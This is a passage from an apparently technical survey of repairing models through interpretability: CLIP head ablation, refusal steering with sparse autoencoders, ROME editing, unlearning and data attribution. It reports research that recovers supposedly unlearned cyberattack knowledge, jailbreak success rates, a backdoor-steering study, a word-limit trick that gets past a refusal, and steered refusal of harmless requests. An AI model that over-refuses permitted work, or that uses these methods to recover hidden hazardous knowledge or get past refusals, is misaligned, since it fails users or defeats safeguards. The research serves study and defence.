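The idea for SHIFT came from a repair to CLIP, a type of model that represents images and text as vectors in the same space. CLIP classifies a picture by finding the label whose vector is most similar to the picture's. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) wrote the image vector as a sum of direct contributions from attention heads and MLPs. Replacing every MLP's contribution with its average across images lowered accuracy on ImageNet by only 1 to 3 points, and the early attention layers also had little effect. That left the last four attention layers, which have 64 heads in total in the mid-sized model, ViT-L.

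The heads' contributions lie in the same space as text, so Gandelsman and colleagues could label them with sentences. Their algorithm, TextSpan, starts with 3,498 descriptions of images. For each head, it picks the description whose direction accounts for the most variation in the head's output across images, removes that direction from the output and repeats. They labelled one head as a geolocation head because its descriptions included "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea" and "Picture taken in Alberta, Canada".

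Gandelsman and colleagues tested a repair on Waterbirds, a dataset that puts pictures of water birds and land birds on backgrounds of water or land. CLIP often misclassifies water birds on land and land birds on water. They replaced the direct contributions of all the location heads with their averages, without retraining. As a baseline, they did the same with ten random heads and kept the best of five attempts.

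| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Original | Best random choice | Location heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (smallest) | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 |
| ViT-L | 47.7 | 57.7 | 72.9 |
| ViT-H (largest) | 37.2 | 37.0 | 43.3 |

The usually quoted gain is 25 points, on ViT-L, but a lucky random choice of parts to switch off gained 10 points. On the largest model the gain was only 6 points, and accuracy on the worst group was still below the 50% expected from guessing between the two kinds of bird.

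Worst-group accuracy also leaves out what happens to the other groups. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) gives all four groups for a similar repair in six models:

| Accuracy before → after (%) | Water bird on water | Water bird on land | Land bird on water | Land bird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 92.0 → 81.4 | 50.7 → 74.6 | 53.4 → 74.4 | 94.8 → 85.7 |
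| DeiT | 98.5 → 97.1 | 73.3 → 81.5 | 78.7 → 88.6 | 99.1 → 98.0 |
| DINO | 98.5 → 94.4 | 80.0 → 91.1 | 83.2 → 94.3 | 98.2 → 95.6 |
| DINOv2 | 99.4 → 98.9 | 96.7 → 98.1 | 97.1 → 97.8 | 100.0 → 99.7 |
| Swin | 98.9 → 98.9 | 83.4 → 87.1 | 89.3 → 92.3 | 99.4 → 99.4 |
| MaxViT | 95.9 → 94.2 | 79.6 → 81.4 | 77.7 → 83.2 | 97.0 → 96.1 |

The repair raised accuracy on birds with misleading backgrounds in every model, but mostly lowered it on birds with their usual backgrounds. For CLIP, the average gain was about 22 points and the average loss about 10, so the repair raises overall accuracy only if more than about 30% of the pictures have misleading backgrounds. Real ducks are usually on or near water, so someone sorting ordinary wildlife photographs with CLIP might well get better results without the repair.

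Part of the loss may come from switching off whole heads. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) argues that this erases the model's knowledge of backgrounds, when the fault lies in the association between background and bird. Its remedy first locates the components that encode each. To find those that represent the background itself, the researchers had the model classify backgrounds instead of birds. They assumed that the components they had found earlier, when classifying birds, encode the association.

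### Turning up a refusal feature

An engineer can also repair a fault by making a helpful feature stronger. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse harmful requests more often. They asked it for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and found fewer than 100 SAE features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They tested candidates from this set on 250 other prompts, then held the best one at a fixed value of 10 or 12 for every prompt. Their baselines included a system prompt with an instruction to consider safety.

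| Phi-3 Mini (%) | Unchanged | Safety prompt | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests (WildGuard) | 58.3 | 69.5 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Refuses harmless requests (WildGuard) | 6.0 | 18.1 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| Successful multi-turn attacks (Crescendo) | 55.9 | 29.4 | 42.7 | 32.6 |
| Academic questions right (MMLU) | 68.8 | 68.0 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| School maths problems right (GSM8K) | 82.5 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

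The feature did what its label suggested, but at the higher setting it also lowered MMLU accuracy most of the way to the 25% that guessing would give. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so excessive caution doesn't explain the drop. The model also chose option C far more often than any other. The safety prompt protected slightly better than the feature against multi-turn attacks, with almost no loss of ability, but it was weaker against single harmful requests.

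O'Brien and colleagues then amplified an unrelated feature for Western philosophy, which could do even more damage. In one answer, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. In a check on Llama 3.1 8B, refusals also rose and accuracy fell, so the problem isn't specific to refusal or to Phi-3. They note that their conclusion matches that of Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), a case study on social biases.

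O'Brien and colleagues don't know why the damage spreads so widely. One likely reason is that holding a feature at 12 on every token gives later layers inputs unlike any in training. Switching a feature off disrupts the model less, because the feature is already at zero on most text and the change has no effect there. They suggest steering only when a separate classifier is unsure about a prompt, which would at least leave ordinary questions unaffected.

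A setting chosen on one kind of prompt can also fail on another. O'Brien and colleagues tuned theirs on WildGuard prompts, but on one of the five Crescendo topics, the lower setting raised the attack success rate from 23.7% to 27.5%.

Harabor, Ye and colleagues had a similar problem in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026) when they tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering. A direction taken from a published probe worked no better than random directions, and no single setting disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking a model. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor wouldn't know the trigger. They also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage to a model's written answers, so the fourth step should include reading some of those answers.

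### When other parts take over

Ablation can also have too little effect. In GPT-2 small, for example, backup heads start copying the right name when the heads that usually copy it are ablated. Heads in later layers read the residual stream after the ablation, so the missing contribution can change what they do.

The rescaling before each layer can also hide a loss, because whatever remains in the stream after an ablation gains influence. Suppose the stream has only two coordinates, 3 and 4, and the model rescales it to length 1. The first coordinate becomes 3/5, or 0.6. If an ablation removes the 4, the first coordinate becomes 1.0 instead, although nothing has responded to the change.

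Models also store facts redundantly, so Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on their work, 15 of the 18 facts they tested each took changes to between 44 and 273 neurons to remove. When they changed the neurons involved in recalling that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American author. Deleting a fact this way may therefore lead a model to give a confident wrong answer instead of saying it doesn't know.

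An engineer should therefore ablate units in groups as well as one at a time. The CLIP repair avoids compensation because it changes only each head's direct contribution to the final sum. Later layers still receive the head's original output, so they can't compensate for its absence. But they may also pass on the background information in that output, and Gandelsman and colleagues list as a limitation that they neglect such indirect effects.

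### Knowledge that is only hidden

Unlearning methods are meant to remove particular knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, usually by further training. As with ablation, developers often judge the result by whether the unwanted behaviour has stopped. Shone and Dunlap studied publicly available models that had undergone unlearning for WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, and found that most of the methods they tested seem only to hide knowledge.

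On the usual test, in which the model picks a letter from A to D, some of these models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities the models gave to the full text of each answer. 凤凰网 reports that 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

Examining the neurons helped show how the methods lowered the scores. Some methods, including those that looked most successful on the usual test, had created something like a backdoor, in which text about cybersecurity acts as a trigger that disrupts the model's computation. Four others (gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR) let the answer form in the middle layers, then suppressed it near the output by driving neurons that are active on all text to between 3 and 50 times their normal strength, or hundreds of times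 with TAR.

A model can give a right answer a high probability for superficial reasons, such as its wording, so the interventions are better evidence than the probabilities alone. Each model has about 460,000 neurons. In several models, resetting a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning brought some of the suppressed answers back to first place. If removing one fact usually takes 44 neurons or more, a few dozen could hardly have stored all those answers. For two other methods, K-FADE and CUT, removing a single direction from the activations raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

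Behavioural experiments also suggest that models can retain facts after unlearning. In 2024 Deeb and Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, according to 凤凰网. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which models that had passed standard forgetting tests appeared to have forgotten much less when researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts.

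Hiding knowledge may be enough if the developer controls the model and only wants it to stop giving certain answers, but not if the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then fine-tune the model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of adversarial fine-tuning, and argues that models aren't organised in a way that suits precise removal of knowledge. It argues for filtering the training data instead.

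### When to edit the weights and when to retrain

An engineer can make the ablation of an MLP neuron permanent, at no running cost, by setting the neuron's column w of W₂ to zero. To fix the neuron at its average activation ā instead, they also change the layer's bias:

b₂ → b₂ + ā · w

SAE features are harder to switch off because they have no weights of their own in the model. The engineer has to run the SAE alongside the model or work out which weights produce the feature. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the second approach: it splits the parameters into interpretable parts, edits those that encode a concept such as Harry Potter, and recombines them. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2026) also uses SAEs to make the removal of a concept persistent.

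A permanent edit is the better choice when the available training data contains the fault. For example, any amount of further training on Marks and colleagues' biographies would have taught the original classifier to keep using gender. An edit also makes sense for someone who has downloaded a model but has neither its training data nor the compute to retrain it. In both cases, the fault should depend on a few units that do little else. The neuron that adds "John" for both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel writer would be a bad one to delete, because the model uses it for unrelated things.

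Retraining is preferable when balanced data exists, when the fault involves many units with other uses, or when the knowledge must be removed permanently. But retraining a large model from scratch on filtered data is extremely expensive. Anthropic and AE Studio have tried a compromise called GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules). They add a removable module for each category of dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses, and update only that module when training on data from its category. Deleting the module is meant to have the same effect as never having trained on that data. The results are preliminary, and Anthropic hasn't used the method in any production model. Developers would have to decide before training what they might later want to remove, so GRAM can't repair a fault that nobody foresaw.

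## Does knowing where a behaviour is computed tell you which parameters to change?

Ablation can remove a behaviour, as SHIFT removed a classifier's reliance on gender, but it can't replace it with a better one. To do that, an engineer has to change the model's parameters, and a large model has billions of them. The obvious way to choose which to change is to find where the model computes the behaviour and change the parameters there. The best-known attempt to do this worked very well, but it is much less clear that choosing parameters by location was the reason.

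### Tracing a fact to the middle layers

GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing to investigate which of the model's 48 layers supply the answer. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that corrupts the input by adding random noise to the tokens of the subject, "The Space Needle". An activation's effect is how much the probability of the right answer rises when they restore the activation's clean value.

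On 1,000 facts that the model knew, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream just before the answer helped, as expected. More surprisingly, so did restoring it much earlier, at the last token of the subject, where the gain peaked at 8.7 percentage points at layer 15. Restoring a single MLP's output did almost nothing, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs then recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

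They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about the subject as the model reads the end of the subject's name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. Zhang and Nanda's comparison with swapped subjects suggests that the noise may exaggerate the peak.

### Writing a new fact into a layer

To test this account, Meng and colleagues tried to change facts by editing one middle layer. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the MLP's second matrix (W₂ earlier, W here) as a memory. The matrix's input, the vector of neuron activations, serves as a key for the subject (unrelated to the keys in attention). Its output, the value, carries information about that subject.

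Suppose the columns of K are the keys already in the memory and the columns of V are their values. If training has made W the best least-squares fit to WK ≈ V, then:

W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

ROME looks for a new matrix W′ that fits the old pairs as well as possible but also satisfies W′k = v, where k is the subject's key and v is the value that would produce the new fact. Minimising the error under that constraint, with a vector L as the Lagrange multiplier, gives:

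W′ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + L kᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing C for K Kᵀ leaves (W′ − W) C = L kᵀ. Since C is symmetric, this means:

W′ = W + L (C⁻¹k)ᵀ

The constraint W′k = v then determines L:

L = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The numerator is the difference between the desired value and the layer's current one. Meng and colleagues estimate C, the uncentred covariance of the keys, from a sample of Wikipedia text. C makes the edit rely less on directions that many other keys share. To get k, they average the subject's key over 50 short random contexts. They find v by gradient descent, searching for an MLP output that makes the model give the new answer without changing how it completes "The Space Needle is a".

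A two-dimensional example shows how the edit affects other facts. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so every key initially maps to itself. Let k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 2). Then L = (0, 2) − (1, 0) = (−1, 2), and the new matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (2, 1).

| Key | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| (0, 1), an unrelated subject | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
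| (0.6, 0.8), a partly similar subject | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 2) |

The edit works, and the output for the key at right angles to k does not change. But the edit also has an unintended effect: the third subject now has exactly the same value as the edited one. In general, the edit changes the output for a key x by L times (C⁻¹k)ᵀx, so the side effect grows with the overlap between x and k.

An engineer who notices the damage might use a second edit to give the third subject, (0.6, 0.8), its old value back. With C still the identity, the second edit's L is (0.6, −1.2), and the matrix's rows become (0.36, 0.48) and (1.28, 0.04). The third subject is now right again, but the first subject maps to (0.36, 1.28) instead of (0, 2), and the unrelated subject maps to (0.48, 0.04) instead of (0, 1). The second edit has partly undone the first because each edit is only guaranteed to set its own fact correctly.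 Real keys have thousands of coordinates and usually overlap less than this, but small errors can still add up over many edits.

Meng and colleagues say that ROME edits one fact at a time and isn't meant for large-scale use. A follow-up method, MEMIT, spreads the changes over several layers to insert many facts at once.

### How well ROME works

The results for single edits were impressive. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements to insert, such as the claim that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of them. The first two columns show how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one. The last column shows how often it still gave the true answer the higher probability for similar subjects that the edit was not meant to affect.

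| GPT-2 XL (%) | Prompt used for the edit | Rewordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer, with a limit on each change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME has the side effect from the worked example, but only mildly. Scores on similar subjects fell by 2.7 points in GPT-2 XL and by 4.1 in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Fifteen volunteers found text generated after a ROME edit more consistent with the new fact than text generated after the limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent. The edited model also generated other false claims that fit the new fact, such as that Curie collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine.

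None of this shows that tracing found the right place to edit. The fine-tuning baselines also changed a single layer, so ROME's advantage over them may come from the form of its update. Meng and colleagues got better evidence by applying ROME at many combinations of layer and token. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and they carried over to rewordings best around layer 18, close to where causal tracing had found the MLPs' largest effect. However, both peaks are averages over many facts, so they don't show whether an engineer can find where to edit one wrong fact by tracing it.

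### The result that broke the link

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and traced each one through the model's 28 layers. Many seemed to sit outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT make their edits: some in layers 1 to 3, others in layers 16 to 20. Then they edited each fact with ROME at layer 6, the default for this model, and separately at eight other layers from the first to the last. They scored each edit by how much of the possible rise in the new answer's probability it achieved:

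score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work better at layers with a large tracing effect. At layer 6 the correlation was −0.13, slightly the wrong way round, and at most other layers it was near zero. Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in the scores each factor could explain:

| What the prediction uses | Share of variation explained |
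|---|---|
| Tracing effect only | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer only | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The 94.7% is less informative than it looks. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, so most of the variation must come from edits at the last layer. When nearly every edit succeeds, there is also very little variation for tracing to predict.

But the finding doesn't depend on this ceiling. Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored edits on rewordings and on similar subjects, used GPT-2 XL instead of GPT-J, and switched to another dataset. They also tested MEMIT, two kinds of fine-tuning, and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, so tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it never added more than 3.2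 percentage points.

The link between causal tracing results and editing success was clearest in a task designed to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible. In this task, the edit makes the model give the right answer even when noise is added to the subject. Nobody needs such an edit in practice, and even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the trace to choose the layer.

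### Why both findings can hold

Causal tracing measures where information about a fact is during a normal run, while editing requires a place where a change can alter the answer. These places can differ because every layer adds its output to the same residual stream, so edits at many layers can work. ROME searches for a value that produces the new answer, so an edit at layer 6 can outweigh what layers 16 to 20 add later.

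Hase and colleagues hypothesise that many layers could store a given fact, and that some happen to. They find this a little puzzling, because shuffling a transformer's layers usually does it great harm, which suggests that it matters where information enters the residual stream. Meng and colleagues had earlier made a similar conjecture, that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. If that is true, there is little reason to expect that tracing a fact will identify the best layer for editing it.

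Tracing was still useful because it drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works best, and to middle-layer MLPs in general. But an engineer needs to learn that only once per model, if at all. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing models' moral judgements, skips causal tracing and applies ROME at the default layer of a software library. Tracing individual facts fails the check proposed at the start, which was whether a different finding would have led to a different fix.

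### Finding the lookup instead of the answer

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, accept this result but attribute it to the kind of localisation used. Causal tracing and attribution patching rank components by their effect on the output. This favours components that turn a fact into an answer, and the model may have other ways to produce the answer. Guo and colleagues instead looked for the MLPs that first add the fact to the subject's representation, and trained only those.

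They worked with Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B on facts about which sport an athlete plays. Probes that predicted the sport from the residual stream became much more accurate between layers 2 and 7 or 8, so they chose the MLPs in those layers. For CounterFact, where the answers don't fall into a few categories, they first found the components that write the answer, then the MLPs that feed those components. They then fine-tuned the chosen parts to replace or remove some facts while preserving other facts and ordinary text prediction.

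The next table shows an attempt to make a model forget who plays basketball. All the localised choices, including the random one, had about the same number of trainable parameters.

| Parts trained | Still answers "basketball", original prompt (%) | Still answers "basketball", multiple choice (%) | General knowledge, MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
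| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

The attribution-patching row shows why testing an edit only on the original prompt can mislead. On that prompt, the edit seems to have removed the knowledge completely, but the model still picks basketball 76.7% of the time when given four sports to choose from. Editing the lookup MLPs clearly worked better. When Guo and colleagues edited the model to associate selected athletes with a new sport, training the lookup MLPs beat the other main methods by more than 40 points on multiple-choice questions about that sport.

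Compared with training the whole model, though, the gain in the table is modest. Guessing among four sports would give 25%, and whole-model training was already below that. The random row is also a poor control. Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate for three of the choices but reused the causal tracing rate for the random components, which barely learned the task. They included a fairer control elsewhere, a random selection of MLPs, and the lookup MLPs also beat that on multiple-choice questions.

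The evidence from relearning is more mixed. Guo and colleagues retrained edited models on the true sports of half the athletes affected by the edits and tested them on the other half. Models edited at the locations causal tracing identified recovered as much as 63% of the lost knowledge, while those edited at the lookup MLPs recovered only about 20%. But the random choices and whole-model training were, in their word, "competitive" with the lookup MLPs on this test. So causal tracing may be an unusually bad guide here, and its poor result doesn't show that the lookup MLPs are an unusually good place to edit.

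One of their tuning experiments suggests another reason why localised training can look good. At the highest learning rate they tried, editing 16 facts by training all of Gemma-7B damaged the model so badly that its accuracy at predicting ordinary text was 6%, compared with 49% when they trained only the lookup MLPs and 46% when they trained the parts chosen by causal tracing. At a suitable learning rate, all three did about equally well. Restricting training to part of the model protects the rest from a badly chosen learning rate, and the two parts they tested gave similar protection.

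Guo and colleagues also tested repeated editing by changing 64 CounterFact facts in four batches of 16. The results were slightly more robust than when they changed all 64 together. This is an easier test than repeated use of ROME, because they continue to train the model on other facts and ordinary text. Keeping a model up to date by editing would require changing far more than 64 facts.

The lookup layers are all early, but neither random control tests the obvious shortcut of training the MLPs in roughly the first quarter of any model without probing. If that worked as well, Guo and colleagues would have found a useful rule that engineers could apply without further interpretability work.

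### Giving some layers more room to learn

Editing facts is a specialised job. Far more often, developers want to make a model better at a task, and they usually do it with some form of low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and learns a small correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

If the weight matrix W has d rows and k columns, the correction added to it is the product BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k and the rank r is small. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 correction to it has 65,536 trainable parameters. Developers normally use the same rank in every layer. If they knew which layers a task depends on, they could give those layers a higher rank and use fewer parameters elsewhere.

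Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of mathematical problem that it initially does badly. They used a form of attribution patching to find the circuit for each task at several points during fine-tuning. The connections between the circuit's components changed two to three times as much as the components themselves. Their method, CircuitLoRA, adds up the changes in connections for each layer and gives the five layers with the largest totals a higher LoRA rank.

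| Accuracy (%) | Share of parameters trained | Add and subtract | Multiply and divide | Number sequences | Common multiples | Linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 16 everywhere | 0.88% | 78.40 | 95.50 | 83.40 | 91.20 | 97.30 |
| Rank 32 in five random layers, 8 elsewhere | 0.72% | 77.50 | 95.50 | 81.70 | 90.40 | 97.70 |
| Rank 32 in five circuit layers, 8 elsewhere | 0.72% | 82.70 | 96.00 | 92.20 | 92.60 | 99.40 |
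| Rank 32 everywhere | 1.75% | 80.50 | 96.25 | 92.70 | 92.80 | 98.60 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 79.20 | 95.75 | 91.50 | 91.40 | 100.00 |

Wang and colleagues compared the circuit layers with random layers that had exactly the same number of trainable parameters, a control that most such studies lack. The circuit layers did better on all five tasks, by about 4 points on average. When the researchers raised the ranks to 64 and 32, the average advantage shrank to about 2 points.

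The practical gain is smaller. Using rank 32 everywhere does about as well as CircuitLoRA, still trains under 2% of the parameters and requires no analysis. CircuitLoRA also needs the circuit from a model already fine-tuned on the task, so a developer has to fine-tune the model once before using the method. After that first run, the developer could easily see which layers' weights had changed most, and using that simpler measure might lead to the same choice of layers.

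Wang and colleagues describe the scores as averages of five runs, but every multiplication and division score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of the 400 test questions, which would be unlikely for averages. If the scores come from single runs, the smaller differences in the table mean little.

Wang and colleagues also tested a method that partly avoids the need to train twice. For two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, they merged the circuits already found for the two operations and used the result to choose layers. Accuracy was 65.5%, compared with 62.3% for random layers and 67.2% using the circuit for the two-step task itself. This is closer to what an engineer would want, because analysis of earlier tasks guides training on a new one. The experiment covered one task on one small model, so it would be worth repeating.

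### Training only the arithmetic heads

*Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (2024) restricts training much more tightly, to single attention heads. It compared prompts such as "42 plus 34 is equal to" with versions that replaced "plus" with a meaningless word, and patched each head in turn to measure its effect on the right answer. In LLaMA2-7B, only a few of the 1,024 heads mattered much, some attending to the numbers and others to the operator. Switching off the most influential heads one after another made accuracy collapse, while switching off random heads changed it by less than about 2%.

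*Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) found a similar concentration in the older Llama-7B. Only three heads lowered arithmetic accuracy by 10 points or more when switched off individually. Switching off the most important one cut accuracy on two-digit addition from 96.8% to 42.9%.

The LLaMA2 researchers then trained only the top 32 heads on mathematical problems and compared this with training the whole model:

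| LLaMA2-7B, accuracy (%) | Before | All parameters trained | 32 heads trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 14.6 | 24.6 | 27.4 |
| AddSub | 30.5 | 53.7 | 50.6 |
| SingleEq | 65.4 | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| SVAMP | 34.7 | 50.3 | 55.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 46.0 | 40.5 | 46.4 |
| CSQA (general questions) | 59.8 | 54.0 | 59.6 |

Training the heads gave slightly larger gains on three of the four mathematical tests, kept the model's general abilities intact and ran more than three times as fast. Results for the 13-billion-parameter model were similar.

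The researchers used random heads as a control when they switched heads off, but not in the main comparison of training methods. The comparison therefore leaves open the most important question, whether the choice of heads matters. Training 1% of a model's parameters will often do less damage than training all of them, whichever 1% it is. Both methods also used the same learning rate, and a lower one might have done less damage to the fully trained model. Training only eight heads already gave a GSM8K score of 25.4%, higher than full training did. Those eight heads may be very well chosen, or a small number of almost any heads may be enough to learn what the training data teaches. Training 32 random heads would have settled this with little compute.

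### Learning a change to the activations

*ReFT* (2024), short for representation fine-tuning, borrows from interpretability the idea of features as directions. It leaves all the weights frozen and learns a correction to the residual stream at chosen layers and token positions. *HEFT* (2025), which builds on it, describes the main version, LoReFT, as an edit within a small subspace:

new h = h + Rᵀ(t(h) − Rh)

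Here R picks out a few directions, Rh is the current position of the activation h along them, and t(h) is a learned linear function that gives the new position. Everything outside these directions stays the same. For example, if h = (3, 4), R picks out the first coordinate, and t(h) = 1, then the new activation is (1, 4).

According to *ReFT*, LoReFT is 15 to 65 times as parameter-efficient as LoRA and performs strongly on benchmarks from four domains. But this is weak evidence that localisation helps. Ordinary training finds the directions LoReFT edits, so nobody has to trace where the model computes the task. The comparison with LoRA also changes the method, whereas a test of localisation would apply the same method at traced and at random places.

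### Neurons that belong to a language

Work on multilingual models, which usually perform worse in languages with little training data, has produced a negative result. Earlier researchers had found neurons that are active mainly on text in one language, and switching these off makes a model worse at producing that language. Changing these neurons therefore seems a natural way to improve the model's performance in that language.

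Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo. To find the neurons, they measured how often each one is active on Wikipedia text in each language, turned these rates into shares p that add up to 1, and computed the entropy:

−Σ p log p

Low scores mark language-specific neurons. A neuron that is equally active in two languages scores 0.69, and one with 99% of its activity in one language and 1% in the other scores 0.06. A second method, based on unusually high activations, chose largely different neurons, which is already a reason to doubt that such a list will be useful.

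The researchers trained the models on a task in English and tested them in another language. One way they tried to improve the results was to set the target language's neurons to their typical values for that language during the test. On XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, setting Llama's neurons to their averages changed accuracy from 80.5% to 79.5% in Vietnamese, from 75.0% to 75.2% in Hindi and from 70.0% to 70.4% in Urdu. In some other settings it lowered accuracy sharply. With Mistral Nemo and the second method, Vietnamese accuracy fell from 80.5% to 67.4%.

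In their other attempt, Mondal and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, using a mask that allowed changes only to the chosen neurons. Accuracy stayed within half a point of the original whether they trained Llama's English neurons, those of the target language or both. Training random neurons gave similar results.

This study does have the random control, and localisation made no difference, but two features of the experiment made a benefit unlikely. Mondal and colleagues also trained the attention layers in every version, which may already have taught the model all it could learn from the data. The data was also in English, and neurons that respond mainly to Vietnamese are seldom active on English text, so they probably received little training signal. The result is therefore good evidence against this method, but weaker evidence against the general idea of using localisation to choose which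 parameters to train.

The neurons may also have been the wrong ones. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) argues that the important neurons here are those that move activations between a language's own region and a region that all languages share. Many of these aren't specific to one language, so a search for language-specific neurons would miss them. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) starts from the negative result and uses the overlap in neurons between languages to choose a third language as a bridge between two others. This choice determines what goes in the prompt, and the parameters stay unchanged.

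## Can a model's internals show what training data will teach it?

When tracing doesn't show which parameters to change, an engineer can change the data instead and let ordinary training adjust the parameters. Changing the data is often the better repair anyway because, unlike an edited weight, a corrected dataset also helps later models that train on it. People can read training examples but not weights. More training on faulty data may also undo a repair made elsewhere.

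It is hard to find the training examples that caused a problem in a model. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) describes the usual process as mostly trial and error. Developers train a model, test it and, if a score has dropped, guess which of about 260,000 examples lowered it.

### What a pair of responses teaches

Those examples come from preference training, a late stage in which the model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better response more likely relative to the other. In theory, preference training looks for the model that earns the highest average reward r without moving far from the starting model π₀. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give the solution as:

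π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here x is the prompt, y is a response, and β controls how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. Suppose two responses start equally likely, one earns 1 more unit of reward than the other, and β is 0.5. After training, the higher-reward response is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other.

The reward is a single number, but several concepts can contribute to it. If accuracy supplies 0.6 of the extra unit and bold type supplies 0.4, accuracy multiplies the odds by about 3.3 and bold type by about 2.2. The model learns to use bold type even though nobody meant to reward it. A developer can't see this from the labels, because they record only which response won.

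### Tracing a known fault to its examples

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Santiago Aranguri and Frank Xiao, studied a fault that arose by itself in OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the non-profit institute Ai2. Ai2 had published versions of the model from before and after DPO, and both refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the request also set a 50-word limit, the earlier version still refused, but the later one complied 95% of the time.

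Their method extends persona vectors, which other researchers had used to screen fine-tuning data for character traits. It describes the fault and every training pair in the same terms:

1. Take a prompt that triggers the fault, and run both the harmful response and the refusal through the earlier version of the model.
2. Average the activations over each response and subtract the refusal's average from the harmful response's.
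3. Average these differences over 150 prompts to get one vector, b.
4. For each training pair, compute the same kind of difference, d, between the preferred and the rejected response.
5. Rank the pairs by cosine similarity, b · d / (‖b‖ ‖d‖).

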